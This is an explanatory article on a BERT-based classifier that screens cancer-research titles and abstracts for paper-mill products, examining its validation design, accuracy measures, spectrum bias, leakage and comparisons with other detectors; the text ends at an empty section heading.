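# How accurate the QUT cancer paper-mill classifier is, and what a flag means

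## What the classifier looks for and how its accuracy is expressed

A paper mill is a business that produces manuscripts, often fabricated, and sells authorship of them to people who need publications. On 29 January 2026 The BMJ published *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, which describes a text classifier that searches cancer research for papers resembling the output of these businesses. Baptiste Scancar, Jennifer Byrne, David Causeur and Adrian Barnett, who have affiliations in Rennes, Sydney and Brisbane, built the classifier. Barnett works at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane. The classifier decides whether to flag a paper from its title and abstract, and doesn't use its images, data or full text. The team ran it on about 2.6 million papers, and it flagged 9.87% of them. What that percentage means depends on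 the classifier's accuracy, which can be measured in several ways that can give very different numbers for the same tool.

### What paper mills sell, and why their papers look alike

The paper-mill trade is large enough to be visible in retraction records. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) counts 246 papers retracted for paper-mill reasons in 2020 and 6,782 in 2023.

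*Retracted papers originating from paper mills* (Candal-Pedreira, Ross and colleagues, 2022) describes some mills that sell authorship first and then handle submission and peer review, and others that wait until a legitimate journal has accepted the paper and then add the buyers' names, sometimes replacing the whole author list. *Protection of the human gene research literature from contract cheating organizations* (Byrne, Park and colleagues, 2022) also describes mills supplying datasets for clients to insert into manuscripts and sending one manuscript to several journals at once. Much of this is allegation or inference, since very few people have studied the mills empirically. Prices are easier to find because mills advertise. *Paper mills expose global market for authorship fraud, Nature analysis finds* (Research Information) reports that seven mills posted more than 18,700 adverts between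 March 2020 and early April 2026, with a median price of nearly $800 for the first-author position and a range from $57 to more than $5,600.

At such prices, a mill can hardly pay for real laboratory work. Byrne and Labbé (2016), in *Striking similarities between publications from China describing single gene knockdown experiments*, estimated that the core experiments in one group of suspect cancer papers would have taken six months to a year. A mill needs plausible manuscripts that cost little, and it can produce a hundred cheaply by writing one and changing details such as the gene and the cancer. Cancer genetics suits this method because a single-gene study yields small datasets that, as Byrne and colleagues point out, anyone with basic text and image software can invent. There are also some 40,000 human genes, each plausibly relevant to several cancers, so the same few experiments can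 be applied to an almost endless supply of topics.

Byrne and Labbé worked through the first detailed example, the gene TPD52L2. Only 19 publications in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, mentioned it in a title or abstract between 1998 and 2016. In 2014 and 2015, four journals published five papers that each described the effects of suppressing this gene in cells from a different cancer (breast, stomach, brain, liver or mouth). The author lists had no apparent overlap, yet the figures showed the same core experiments in the same order, and every paper concluded that the gene deserved more study and might matter for treatment. Byrne and Labbé proposed a "theme and variations" model, in which the neglected gene is the theme and the cancers are the variations.

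They also measured how similar the texts were, using intertextual distance, which runs from 0, for two texts that use the same words at the same frequencies, to 1, for two texts with no word in common. Among 4,094 papers from a single medical journal, the average distance between two papers was 0.65, and only 1% of distances fell below 0.55. Among 15 suspect papers (the original five and ten more), the average was 0.44. Part of the gap comes from how the papers were selected. Byrne and Labbé had picked the ten by eye for their resemblance to the five, and all 15 report the same kind of experiment, while the journal covers clinical and experimental medicine in general. Even so, the least similar pair among the 15 had a distance of 0.51, and only about 0.25% of pairs from the journal were closer than that.

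Other investigators found templates through images. In *The raw truth about paper mills*, Christopher recalls that image checks at the publisher FEBS Press in early 2018 turned up manuscripts with what looked like systematically fabricated data "following a recurring template". In 2020, the image analyst Elisabeth Bik described more than 400 papers with near-identical backgrounds in their Western blots (pictures of protein bands). Her post on Science Integrity Digest was called *The Tadpole Paper Mill* because the bands looked like tadpoles. Most of the papers also had similarly structured titles. Bik cautioned that this is not necessarily a problem by itself, particularly when the authors' first language is not English, and treated it as a sign only in combination with the images. A classifier that uses only titles and abstracts lacks the image evidence.

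Ordinary plagiarism software does not catch these papers. *How Naunyn-Schmiedeberg’s Archives of Pharmacology deals with fraudulent papers from paper mills* records that all the mill papers the journal handled had passed its routine text-similarity check. Such software searches for passages that match existing documents, and a template with new gene names and altered wording leaves few of them. Byrne and Labbé also suggest that if a mill submits similar manuscripts at the same time, the software cannot match them to each other because none has been published yet.

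A statistical trace may still survive the rewording. *Analyzing the Evolution of Scientific Misconduct* (Bless, Waldis and colleagues, 2025) compared papers retracted for any reason with highly cited papers from the same fields and years. The retracted papers repeated nouns more often. Over a whole document, the number of different nouns divided by the total averaged 0.57 in the retracted papers and 0.68 in the highly cited ones. Within single sentences the difference was much smaller (0.92 against 0.95).

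Most of this evidence concerns figures and full texts, but Scancar and colleagues hypothesized that the templates also extend to titles and abstracts, and that they are specific to a field and type of publication. So they built the BMJ classifier only for original cancer research articles and left out literature reviews and clinical trials, which they expect mills to write from other templates.

### From an abstract to a flag

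The team trained a language model on two sets of labelled examples, and the model learned the differences between them without a written description of what a template looks like.

The first set came from Retraction Watch, an organisation that records retractions and the reasons for them, including "paper mill". Its staff assign that tag mainly on the basis of the publisher's retraction notice, as Candal-Pedreira and colleagues explain. Some notices mention a paper mill explicitly, while others use a euphemism such as "third party editing service". Staff also use PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers, and a list of probable mill papers compiled by Bik and other investigators. The strength of the evidence behind the tag therefore varies between papers, a limitation that Scancar and colleagues acknowledge. They found 5,657 tagged retractions in PubMed, of which 2,270 were in cancer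 research, and discarded 68 because a retraction notice had replaced the original text. That left 2,202 cases, the term for test or training papers that carry the paper-mill label.

The team added 2,202 controls to these. The controls were papers presumed genuine, taken from elite journals and from countries with at most one paper-mill retraction in cancer research. The team used 3,082 of the 4,404 papers to train the model and 771 to tune its settings, and held back the other 551 to test it.

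The model is BERT, which Google released in 2018. Google trained it on a large body of general English by hiding words and having the model predict them from the words on either side, so BERT already contains much information about how words are used in context. Turning such a pretrained model into a classifier takes comparatively little work. One adds a small output layer, which starts from random values, and continues the training on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. The team compared BERT with five related models, some of them pretrained on biomedical text and some able to take longer inputs, and chose BERT because it performed well and needed little computing power. The choice probably sacrificed little performance. When Bless and colleagues trained seven such models to detect paper-mill articles, BERT reached 0.905 on a combined score with a maximum of 1, and the best model,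 whose pretraining included scientific text, reached 0.926.

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) at a time and cuts off the rest. A long abstract would lose its ending, which usually contains the conclusions. Scancar and colleagues therefore split every title and abstract into sentences and fed these in one by one. During training, each sentence carried the label of its paper, so even an ordinary sentence from a mill paper counted as a mill sentence. Ordinary sentences occur under both labels, though, so training should push their scores towards the middle.

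To classify a new paper, the program gives the title and each sentence of the abstract a probability of belonging to the paper-mill class, then takes the plain average. For example, if a title and four sentences receive 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6 (invented numbers), the average is 0.68. The program compares this average with a threshold to decide whether to flag the paper. It would flag this one at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8. Scancar and colleagues chose a threshold that favours specificity, accepting that the program would miss more mill papers so that it would flag fewer genuine ones.

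Because of the averaging, one stock sentence in an otherwise original abstract will rarely be enough for a flag. Averaging also discards the order of the sentences, but the team tried a second model that took order into account and it did no better. The classifier processes each sentence separately, so it cannot detect words that recur from one sentence to the next, which is where Bless and colleagues found most of the repetition in retracted papers. Its signal must come from within single sentences, through their phrasing, their vocabulary or perhaps their subject. The team cannot tell which, because a model of this kind does not directly show which features it uses.

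The average is also not the probability that a paper came from a mill. Half of the training papers were cases, but there is no reason to think that half of all cancer papers come from mills. Scancar and colleagues list calibration, which would match scores to real frequencies, as a possible improvement.

### What the authors mean by a flag

Scancar and colleagues use "flagged" only for papers whose titles and abstracts are textually similar to those of retracted papers with the paper-mill tag. "Flagging is a statistical screen, not an attribution of misconduct," they write. They write that a flagged paper may have real paper-mill features or features of some other kind of misconduct. It may instead be original work that a mill copied, or whose authors took inspiration from mill papers without knowing what they were, or the model may be wrong.

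If the question is whether a paper came from a mill, a flag on an honest paper that a mill later copied is an error, and every measure below counts it as one. The classifier has still in a sense worked properly, because the resemblance is real.

In the press release from QUT (2026), Barnett calls the tool a "scientific spam filter". The release adds that the findings are not confirmed fraud and that human specialists should check them. The tool works like a spam filter, but its results are harder to check. The owner of a mailbox can open a suspect message and tell in seconds whether it is spam, whereas nobody can establish where a paper came from by rereading its abstract.

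### The measures of accuracy

A hypothetical classifier screens 1,000 papers, of which 100 come from paper mills and 900 are genuine. It flags 80 of the mill papers and 45 of the genuine ones. All the measures that matter for the BMJ classifier can be calculated from counts like these.

| Measure | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all the papers that really come from mills | 100 of 1,000 = 10% |
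| Sensitivity | Share of mill papers that the classifier flags | 80 of 100 = 80% |
| Specificity | Share of genuine papers that it leaves unflagged | 855 of 900 = 95% |
| False-positive rate | Share of genuine papers that it flags (one minus specificity) | 45 of 900 = 5% |
| Accuracy | Share of all papers that it classifies correctly | 80 + 855 = 935 of 1,000 = 93.5% |
| Flag rate | Share of all papers that it flags | 80 + 45 = 125 of 1,000 = 12.5% |
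| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged papers that really come from mills | 80 of 125 = 64% |

In a real test, nobody knows for certain which papers came from mills, so the test treats the cases as mill papers and the controls as genuine ones.

The false-positive rate, which is the share of genuine papers that are flagged, is easy to confuse with the positive predictive value, which is the share of flags that are correct. In the example, the false-positive rate is 5%, but 45 of the 125 flags (36%) are wrong, because there are so many genuine papers that a small fraction of them makes up a large part of the flags.

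It follows that the positive predictive value changes with the mix of papers even when the classifier stays exactly the same. In symbols, with prevalence *p*:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + false-positive rate × (1 − *p*))

The next table keeps sensitivity at 80% and specificity at 95% and varies only the number of mill papers among the 1,000.

| Prevalence | Mill papers flagged | Genuine papers flagged | Flag rate | Accuracy | Positive predictive value |
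|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 of 500 | 25 of 500 | 42.5% | 87.5% | 94% |
| 10% | 80 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 12.5% | 93.5% | 64% |
| 2% | 16 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 6.5% | 94.7% | 25% |

The top row resembles a typical test set, half cases and half controls, and nearly every flag in it is correct. In the bottom row, three out of four flags fall on genuine papers. Scancar and colleagues also note that their tool's positive predictive value depends on the true prevalence of mill papers in cancer research, which is unknown. The flag rate is not a reliable estimate of that prevalence, because it is more than three times the prevalence in the bottom row and somewhat below it in the top row.

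Accuracy is the easiest figure to put in a headline, but it is probably the least helpful of the seven. In the table, it rises while the positive predictive value falls sharply, because there are many genuine papers and the classifier gets most of them right. At a prevalence of 2%, a program that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 98%. Accuracy is also easy to misread. QUT said the model "correctly identified suspicious papers 91 per cent of the time", but 91% was its accuracy over cases and controls together in the test on the 551 papers set aside. Its sensitivity, the share of suspicious papers it identified, was 87%.

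Sensitivity and specificity depend on which papers serve as cases and controls, but not on prevalence, which is why researchers report them as properties of the test. If genuine papers in the wider literature read more like templates than the controls did, specificity will be lower there than in the evaluation, and even a modest drop makes flags much less reliable. In the example with 100 mill papers, a fall in specificity from 95% to 90% doubles the false flags from 45 to 90 and lowers the positive predictive value from 64% to 47%.

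## Tests on papers already labelled as paper-mill or genuine

Scancar and colleagues tested the classifier on two sets of papers. The internal validation used the 551 papers held back from the training collection. Of these, 276 were cases, all retractions with Retraction Watch's paper-mill tag, and 275 were controls. The external validation used 6,194 papers from outside that collection. Its 3,094 cases came from online lists by image-integrity experts, who search published figures for signs of manipulation, and its 3,100 controls were new. The classifier flagged 87% of the cases in both tests. It flagged 4% of the controls in the internal validation and 1% in the external one.

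| | Internal validation | 95% interval | External validation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 239 of 276 = 86.6% | 82.1% to 90.1% | 2,698 of 3,094 = 87.2% | 86.0% to 88.3% |
| Specificity | 263 of 275 = 95.6% | 92.5% to 97.5% | 3,073 of 3,100 = 99.1% | 98.7% to 99.4% |
| Accuracy | 502 of 551 = 91.1% | 88.4% to 93.2% | 5,771 of 6,194 = 93.2% | 92.5% to 93.8% |

The counts come from the article, but the intervals do not. Scancar and colleagues computed none for these figures, on the grounds that they had used fixed validation sets. A fixed set is still a sample, though, and another 551 papers from the same sources would have given somewhat different percentages. The intervals in the table follow Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions that works well near 100%. With *s* for the observed share, *n* for the number of papers and *z* = 1.96:

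interval = (*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For the internal sensitivity, *s* is 239/276 = 0.866 and *n* is 276. The numerator is 0.873 ± 0.041 and the denominator is 1.014, so the interval is 0.861 ± 0.040, or 82.1% to 90.1%.

The formula wrongly assumes that papers from the same mill are independent. If the cases came in batches of five, and the classifier always flagged or missed a whole batch together, the 3,094 cases would carry about as much information as 619 independent ones. The interval for the external sensitivity would then be a little more than twice as wide, roughly 84% to 90%. The intervals also account only for random variation. The range of 98.7% to 99.4% describes how well the classifier clears controls of the kind the team selected, and it would be just as narrow if those controls were unusually easy.

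The false-positive rate was five times higher in the internal validation (12 of 275 controls, or 4.4%) than in the external set (27 of 3,100, or 0.9%). Among 10,000 genuine papers, these rates would produce about 436 and 87 false flags respectively. Chance is a very unlikely explanation, because at the external rate the internal validation should have produced two or three false positives instead of 12. Scancar and colleagues pooled the two tests when they analysed the errors, and describe false positives as rare, at 39 of 3,375 (1.2%). This pooled rate mostly reflects the external result, because 92% of the controls come from the external set.

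The classifier did better on outside data than on papers held back from its own training collection, which is unusual. The most likely reason is that the team chose different kinds of controls for the two tests.

### Why the accuracy figure does not carry over

Business Standard (2026) repeated QUT's mistake of giving the 91% accuracy as the share of suspicious papers identified. The classifier flagged 239 of the 276 cases, so it missed 13% of them rather than 9%.

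Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the mix of papers:

accuracy = sensitivity × share of cases + specificity × share of controls

Scancar and colleagues used nearly equal numbers of paper-mill and control papers in each test, so accuracy is close to the average of sensitivity and specificity. For the internal validation, this is 0.5 × 86.6% + 0.5 × 95.6% = 91.1%. They cite an estimate that about 3% of papers in biology and medicine come from mills. At that prevalence, the same sensitivity and specificity would give an accuracy of 0.03 × 86.6% + 0.97 × 95.6% = 95.3%, and the external figures would give 98.8%. A program that never flagged anything would be 97% accurate at the same prevalence.

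*Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* explains that when investigators sample patients and controls separately, from a source population of unknown size, they cannot calculate the probability of disease after a positive test result. The same limitation applies to the positive predictive value of the BMJ classifier, because the team set the ratio of paper-mill to genuine papers itself.

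### How reliable the labels are

Scancar and colleagues acknowledge in the article that some labels may be wrong, although QUT's press release says the team tested the model on "verified examples".

For the internal cases, the tag depends mainly on the publisher's investigation, and publishers have no standard method for investigating. The largest group of these cases comes from Wiley, mostly through its subsidiary Hindawi, which retracted nearly 11,000 suspected mill papers over two years. At that pace, Wiley can hardly have examined every paper as closely as a university would examine a single fraud accusation.

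Experts identified the external cases from evidence of image manipulation. Researchers can manipulate images without a mill's help, for instance by presenting a picture from one experiment as the result of another that failed. Scancar and colleagues also note that the experts may differ in their methods and in how openly they describe them.

Wrong labels among the cases can raise or lower the measured sensitivity, depending on what the mislabelled papers are like. Suppose 10% of the external cases, or 309 papers, did not come from mills. If the classifier treated them like the external controls, it would have flagged only about three of them. The other 2,695 flags would be on the 2,785 real mill papers, so the true sensitivity would be 97%. But if the mislabelled papers shared subjects and phrasing with mill papers, the classifier might flag 87% of them too. The true sensitivity would then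 be 87%, but about 270 false positives would be counted as successes. The published results are not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

A bigger problem is that every case is a paper that somebody caught. Investigators often catch mill papers because their images, layouts or wording repeat, so papers from mills that vary their products more will be rarer in both sets of cases. Scancar and colleagues acknowledge that the known papers may be only a fraction of the total, and that the model will probably detect the textual features in its training set rather than those of mill papers in general. The 87% sensitivity therefore applies to mill papers similar to those already found. Nobody has measured sensitivity for the rest, and it is probably lower.

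The retractions in the training collection peak in 2022, and Wiley, Spandidos and Informa published the most. The experts' cases used for external validation peak in 2019 and 2020, and Springer Nature published the most. If the classifier had only learned the habits of Hindawi's journals in 2022, it should have done worse on the experts' cases, but it did equally well, which is reassuring. The two collections differ much less in subject. Common topics in the titles of both include lung cancer, microRNAs and long non-coding RNAs (molecules that help to regulate genes), so the test provides little evidence of how well the classifier detects mills that write about other subjects.

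### Papers from one mill in both training and test sets

The team split the training collection at random, paper by paper, with equal numbers of cases and controls in each part. It did not keep papers from the same mill together, so versions of one manuscript sold by a mill could be in both the training papers and the 551 test papers. Machine-learning researchers call this leakage. The classifier could then identify a test paper because it was trained on a near-copy, which is easier than identifying a paper from an unfamiliar mill.

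Even if batches were small, a test paper would often have another paper from its batch in the training set. About 70% of the papers went into training. If a test paper belongs to a batch of five, like the TPD52L2 papers that Byrne and Labbé found, the chance that none of the other four went into training is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or less than 1%. For a batch of two, it is 30%. Nobody knows how many of the 2,202 cases belong to such batches, because the retraction data do not reliably show which mill produced a paper.

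The external validation solves only part of the problem. Scancar and colleagues describe the experts' dataset as entirely independent of Retraction Watch and excluded papers that appeared in both, but the same mills may have produced papers in each. The two sources are also connected, because Retraction Watch's staff use PubPeer comments and one of the experts' lists when they assign the paper-mill tag.

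Sensitivity did not fall in the external validation, where near-copies of training papers are presumably less common. This is evidence that leakage did not greatly inflate the internal result, although the internal interval is too wide to rule out a drop of two or three points. A stricter test would hold back every paper from certain mills, or every paper published after a certain date, and train the classifier only on the others.

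### Which papers served as controls

The 275 internal controls come from the 2,202 controls that Scancar and colleagues chose for the training collection. About a third of the 2,202 were random cancer papers from institutions in Sweden, Finland and Norway, which have no recorded paper-mill retractions in the field. Another third were papers by authors from other countries in four elite journals (*Cell*, *Cancer Cell*, *Molecular Cell* and *The EMBO Journal*). Another 600 (more than a quarter) were among the most cited cancer papers from Taiwan, which has one such retraction. The remaining 101 (about 5%) were by authors at Chinese institutions in the same four journals. The team added the Taiwanese and Chinese papers to make the model less likely to mistake Chinese authors' English for a sign of a mill.

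For the external validation, the team drew controls only from the three Nordic countries and the four elite journals, with no separate group of Taiwanese or Chinese papers. This is the most visible difference between the two sets of controls. It would explain the gap in specificity if the classifier flagged Taiwanese and Chinese controls more often than the others, but the team does not report which groups the 12 false positives in the internal validation came from.

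In the external validation, the controls are much less independent of the training data than the cases are. The 3,100 controls are new papers, but they come from the same countries and journals as two-thirds of the controls used in training. Abstracts in *Cell* have been through demanding editors and usually report large projects, and the model trained on hundreds of them. The 99% specificity shows that the model can correctly classify more papers of these kinds, but it is weak evidence of how well the model classifies genuine papers from other countries and journals.

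The team then checked every control on PubPeer and removed any with a reported problem. This should have removed some undetected mill papers, but it may also have removed genuine papers that had raised suspicion, which are the ones a classifier is most likely to get wrong. A clean record on PubPeer is also weak evidence that a paper is sound, because most papers have no comments there.

The article doesn't describe matching controls to cases by topic, year or type of journal, so the model could tell many cases from controls without recognising a template. If a sentence about a microRNA in lung cancer is common among the cases and rare among the controls, the subject alone will raise that sentence's score. The hardest papers for such a model to classify correctly would be honest, routine studies of the same molecules in ordinary journals. The Nordic papers must include some routine work because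 the team picked them at random, but no part of the control set focuses on these difficult papers.

### The reason for this choice

Scancar and colleagues had good reason not to draw controls at random from all cancer research, because random controls would include undetected mill papers. If 10% of the literature came from mills, about 310 of 3,100 random controls would be mill papers, and a classifier with 87% sensitivity would flag about 270 of them. Its measured specificity could not exceed about 91%, even if it never flagged a genuine paper. If the same 310 papers were used as controls in training, the model would learn to associate template sentences with genuine papers.

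The team therefore accepted controls that are less likely than the wider literature to include fabricated papers, but also less typical of it. It calls them "proxies for quality research, not verified genuine papers" and says that the choice is open to criticism. It warns that a strong contrast between genuine and fabricated texts may limit the model's sensitivity to subtler fabrication. The loss of specificity among ordinary genuine papers matters at least as much when interpreting a flag.

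Pure controls are also easier to justify for training than for testing. A team can train a model on clear examples and still test it on ordinary papers, if experts examine those papers individually. Such a test would be slow and its labels imperfect, but a few hundred ordinary papers, chosen at random and examined in full, would give a better estimate of specificity in the wider literature than several thousand from *Cell* and Scandinavia. Scancar and colleagues propose something similar for future work, with manual checks on a larger and more diverse set of Chinese publications.

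### What medical testing suggests about inflated specificity

Medical researchers have studied this kind of design for decades. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016), in an abstract in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, call it a two-gate design because participants come from two distinct populations, people with confirmed disease and people without identifiable disease. They say methodologists do not recommend it as the main evaluation of a test, except at the very start, because of spectrum bias, which arises when participants cover only part of the range of people the test will be used on in practice. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the typical participants as "the sickest of the sick" and the "healthiest of the healthy". Very sick patients make sensitivity look too high, and very healthy controls do the same for specificity.

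*The diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for Lyme borreliosis in Europe* reviewed 57 case-control studies and rated all of them at high risk of bias in patient selection, because the design leaves out "difficult to diagnose" patients. The BMJ study similarly leaves out routine genuine papers on fashionable molecules and mill papers that nobody has caught.

The Lyme review also criticises studies that chose the cut-off for a positive result after seeing the data. A cut-off chosen to suit one set of patients will look more accurate on those patients than on others. The main text of the BMJ article does not give the cut-off for a flag or say which papers the team used to choose it. If the team used the 771 tuning papers, the test results are unaffected. If it used the test papers, the results overstate the classifier's accuracy, though probably not by much, because a single cut-off can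 be fitted only loosely to thousands of papers.

The radiology article gives some evidence on the size of spectrum bias in medicine. It cites a review by Lijmer and colleagues of 184 diagnostic studies, in which case-control designs overstated the diagnostic odds ratio about threefold. This ratio is the odds of a positive result among the sick divided by the odds among the healthy. In the external validation, the classifier cleared 3,073 controls and flagged 27, which is odds of 114 to 1 against a flag. If its odds ratio were also overstated threefold, and the whole error lay in specificity, the true odds would be 38 to 1, and the false-positive rate would rise only from 0.9% to 2.6%.

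The same correction to the internal validation lowers the odds from 22:1 to about 7:1 and raises the false-positive rate from 4.4% to 12%. A rate of 12% is too high for cancer research as a whole, because the classifier flagged only 9.87% of the entire corpus, averaged over mill papers and genuine papers. As long as it flags mill papers at least as often as genuine ones, the false-positive rate cannot exceed 9.87%, so specificity across the corpus is at least 90%, whatever the controls were like. Specificity may still be lower for particular groups of papers, and the false-positive rate across the corpus could be up to eleven times the external figure.

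Two-gate designs do not always inflate results. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* pooled studies of a genetic test, then repeated the analysis without four studies that had enrolled controls not suspected of having the disease. The remaining five gave a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, little different from the full analysis. This is probably partly because the test looks for DNA from the tuberculosis bacterium, which patients with other spinal diseases do not carry. The BMJ classifier looks for resemblance in wording, which genuine papers can have to any degree. It is therefore more exposed to spectrum bias than a test for a specific molecule.

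Two text classifiers can score almost the same in validation but differ by a factor of two in how many papers they flag in use. In tests by Bless and colleagues, their best model, SciDeBERTa, had a combined score of 0.926 for paper-mill detection, and ModernBERT had 0.914. The researchers then ran the models on a random sample of research papers from 1980 to 2024. SciDeBERTa flagged up to 20% of them as mill products, twice as many as ModernBERT. Both models had found most of the known mill papers in the test, so they should also agree on many of the mill papers in the sample. Most of the extra flags therefore probably fell on ordinary papers. The test had revealed little about how often the models flag such papers, because its controls were all highly cited.

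### How the results compare with other detectors

Several other groups have trained models to detect retracted or fraudulent papers, and most report lower scores. The usual measure is F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags in the test that are correct. F1 is twice the number of correctly flagged papers, divided by the sum of that doubled number and the total number of errors. The BMJ classifier's F1 is 478 / (478 + 12 + 37) = 0.91 in the internal validation and 0.93 in the external validation.

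Fletcher and Stevenson (2025), in *Predicting retracted research*, used much harder controls. They paired each retracted paper with a random unretracted paper from the same journal and year, giving 9,028 papers in all. Their best model classified 68% correctly and BERT only 61%, where guessing would give 50%. The models' inputs were the title, abstract, topic, first author, country and citation count. When Fletcher and Stevenson removed these inputs one at a time from their simpler models, removing the abstract hurt performance least.

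In *Automated Detection of Fake Biomedical Papers* (2025), Hussain, Sabel and colleagues compared 4,634 biomedical papers retracted for reasons that suggested fakery with 6,624 controls matched by subject. They found the controls by searching PubMed for the most important words in the retracted papers' titles. Their best model had 86% accuracy and 83% sensitivity, but it used details of the journal and authors as well as titles and abstracts, and its most important feature was a Chinese affiliation. With only titles and abstracts, accuracy fell to 79% and sensitivity to 71%. Hussain and colleagues do not give a specificity for this version, but they report that 76% of its flags were correct. For every 100 retracted papers and 143 controls, it therefore flagged 71 of the retracted papers and about 22 of the controls, a false-positive rate of roughly 16%. That is more than three times the rate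 in the BMJ classifier's internal validation.

In *Pub-Guard-LLM*, Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025) trained a larger language model to estimate the risk of retraction and explain its reasons. Their benchmark contains 12,192 biomedical papers, and about a quarter of those in its main part were retracted. They kept papers on breast, lung, ovarian and colorectal cancer out of the training set to test the model on unfamiliar diseases, and it reached F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.82 on these papers. Its average F1 was 0.76 with data on the reputation of authors, institutions and journals, and 0.67 without. The BMJ classifier receives no such data, but many of its controls come from elite journals, so it may have learned how prestigious papers read and gained some of the same advantage indirectly.

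| Detector | Cases | Controls | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scancar and colleagues, external validation | Cancer papers on image experts' lists | Nordic and elite-journal papers | 0.93 |
| Scancar and colleagues, internal validation | Cancer papers retracted as mill products | Nordic, elite-journal and highly cited Taiwanese papers | 0.91 |
| Bless and colleagues, BERT | Papers retracted as mill products | Most cited papers from the same years and fields | 0.91 |
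| Bless and colleagues, BERT | Papers retracted for falsified or fabricated data | Most cited papers from the same years and fields | 0.77 |
| Hussain and colleagues, text only | Biomedical papers retracted for signs of fakery | PubMed papers on similar topics | 0.74 |
| Chen and colleagues, without reputation data | Biomedical papers retracted for any reason | Other biomedical papers in PubMed | 0.67 |
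| Fletcher and Stevenson, BERT | Papers retracted for any reason | Papers from the same journal and year | 0.61 |

The lower scores in the table may reflect differences in the cases as well as more ordinary controls. The three highest scores are for paper-mill products alone, while the lower ones are for sets that include papers retracted for honest errors, fabricated data and other reasons that may leave no trace in an abstract. The two rows from Bless and colleagues use the same kind of controls and the same model, but the F1 is 0.14 lower for falsified data than for mill products. Mill papers therefore seem easier to recognise from their text than other bad papers.

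Training also differed, because Fletcher and Stevenson adjusted only the last layers of BERT, which usually gives weaker results than retraining the whole model. F1 also tends to be lower when cases are a minority of the test set, as they are in the work of Chen and colleagues. So easy controls could account for a large or a small part of the gap between 0.61 and 0.91. To settle the matter, a study would need to test a detector of mill papers alone against ordinary papers on the same subjects from the same journals, which none of these studies did.

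### What outsiders can test

Scancar and colleagues have not released the trained model or its code, because people could use them to evade detection. A mill with a copy could run each manuscript through the classifier and reword the highest-scoring sentences until the average fell below the threshold. For the same reason, the three journals trying out the tool on submissions do not tell authors when a paper is flagged. Editors there follow up flags with other checks, so the trial might have provided independent evidence about accuracy, but the team collected no data from it.

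Other groups have weighed the risk differently. Hussain and colleagues released their data and code but disguised the names of some features in their paper. Bless and colleagues published everything, including the trained models, and argued that "security through obscurity is rarely an effective strategy in the long term". Secrecy probably does make evasion harder in the short term, but it also leaves readers of the BMJ article to take the specificity largely on trust, and that is the figure that most needs an outside check.

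Because the training data come from public sources, another group could build a similar classifier and test it on harder controls. This would show whether the method is sound, but not how this particular model behaves, because the controls and tuning would differ. The list of flagged papers, which Barnett will share on reasonable request, is more useful. The team screened every paper in its cancer corpus, so the classifier cleared any paper in the corpus that is not on the list. An outside group could pick several hundred ordinary papers from the corpus, have experts examine them without knowing which ones were flagged, and compare the experts' judgements with the classifier's. This would give an estimate of specificity on typical papers without access to the model.

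The list would not include scores, so outsiders could not see whether a paper had narrowly crossed the threshold or how the results would change at a stricter one. They also could not edit a text and run it again to test, for example, whether the classifier would flag a genuine abstract if its subject were replaced with a microRNA and every other word stayed the same. Only people with access to the model can find out how much of a score comes from the template and how much from the topic.

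## A check on papers with known laboratory errors

Scancar and colleagues also ran the classifier on 873 cancer papers that were already under suspicion because three earlier studies had found errors in the materials they describe. Some contain DNA or RNA sequences that do not match the gene they are supposed to, or that nobody can verify. Others report experiments on cell lines that are misidentified or may not exist. The classifier flagged 630 of the 873 (72%), compared with 87% of the cases in the two validation tests.

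The team removed 29 papers that were already in the training or validation sets. They expected the classifier to flag most of the remaining papers but not all, because honest researchers make such errors too. For the same reason, Scancar and colleagues write that the analysis "was not intended to measure model performance directly".

### Wrong sequences

Experiments on a single gene depend on short pieces of DNA or RNA that match part of that gene. Readers can't tell by eye which gene a sequence matches, so they tend to trust the paper's description. But anyone can check it with Blastn, a free program that searches public databases for matching sequences.

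Park, West and colleagues (2022), in *Identification of human gene research articles with wrongly identified nucleotide sequences*, partly automated this check. Their program, Seek & Blastn, extracts each sequence from a paper and the description beside it, runs the sequence through Blastn and reports any disagreement. The team then checked the reported papers by hand. They found 1,535 wrong sequences in 712 of the more than 11,700 papers screened. About two-thirds of the wrong sequences matched a different gene or sequence from the one claimed, and 27% matched nothing in humans. The other 6% were supposed to match no human gene but did match one.

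One supposedly inactive RNA sequence recurs in many papers. In a knockdown experiment, researchers suppress a gene in some cells with RNA that matches it. They treat other cells with RNA that should match no human gene, so that any difference between the two groups comes from the loss of the gene. Park and colleagues found errors in 75 papers about knocking down single genes. In 31 of these, the supposedly inactive RNA was the recurring sequence or a close variant, which matches TPD52L2, the gene in Byrne and Labbé's series of five papers. The comparison cells in these papers are therefore not normal, because they have lost TPD52L2. When the paper is about TPD52L2 itself, both groups of cells lose the same gene and should behave alike. Yet Park and colleagues found papers in which the supposedly inactive RNA matched the gene under study and still gave the expected normal result.

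In *Verification of nucleotide sequence reagent identities in original publications*, Pathmendra, Park and colleagues (2024) checked papers in two prestigious journals. They worked entirely by hand because *Molecular Cancer* puts most sequences in supplementary files that Seek & Blastn cannot easily process. They found wrong sequences in 91 of the 334 *Molecular Cancer* papers they could check from four years between 2014 and 2020. Another six had no demonstrably wrong sequences but had some that the team could not verify. They also checked 42 *Oncogene* papers from 2020 that mentioned microRNAs or circular RNAs (RNA molecules joined into a loop), and found wrong sequences in 21. The BMJ check includes 113 papers from this study, but only 112 had demonstrably wrong sequences, so at least one must be among the six *Molecular Cancer* papers with unverified sequences.

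### Cell lines that may not exist

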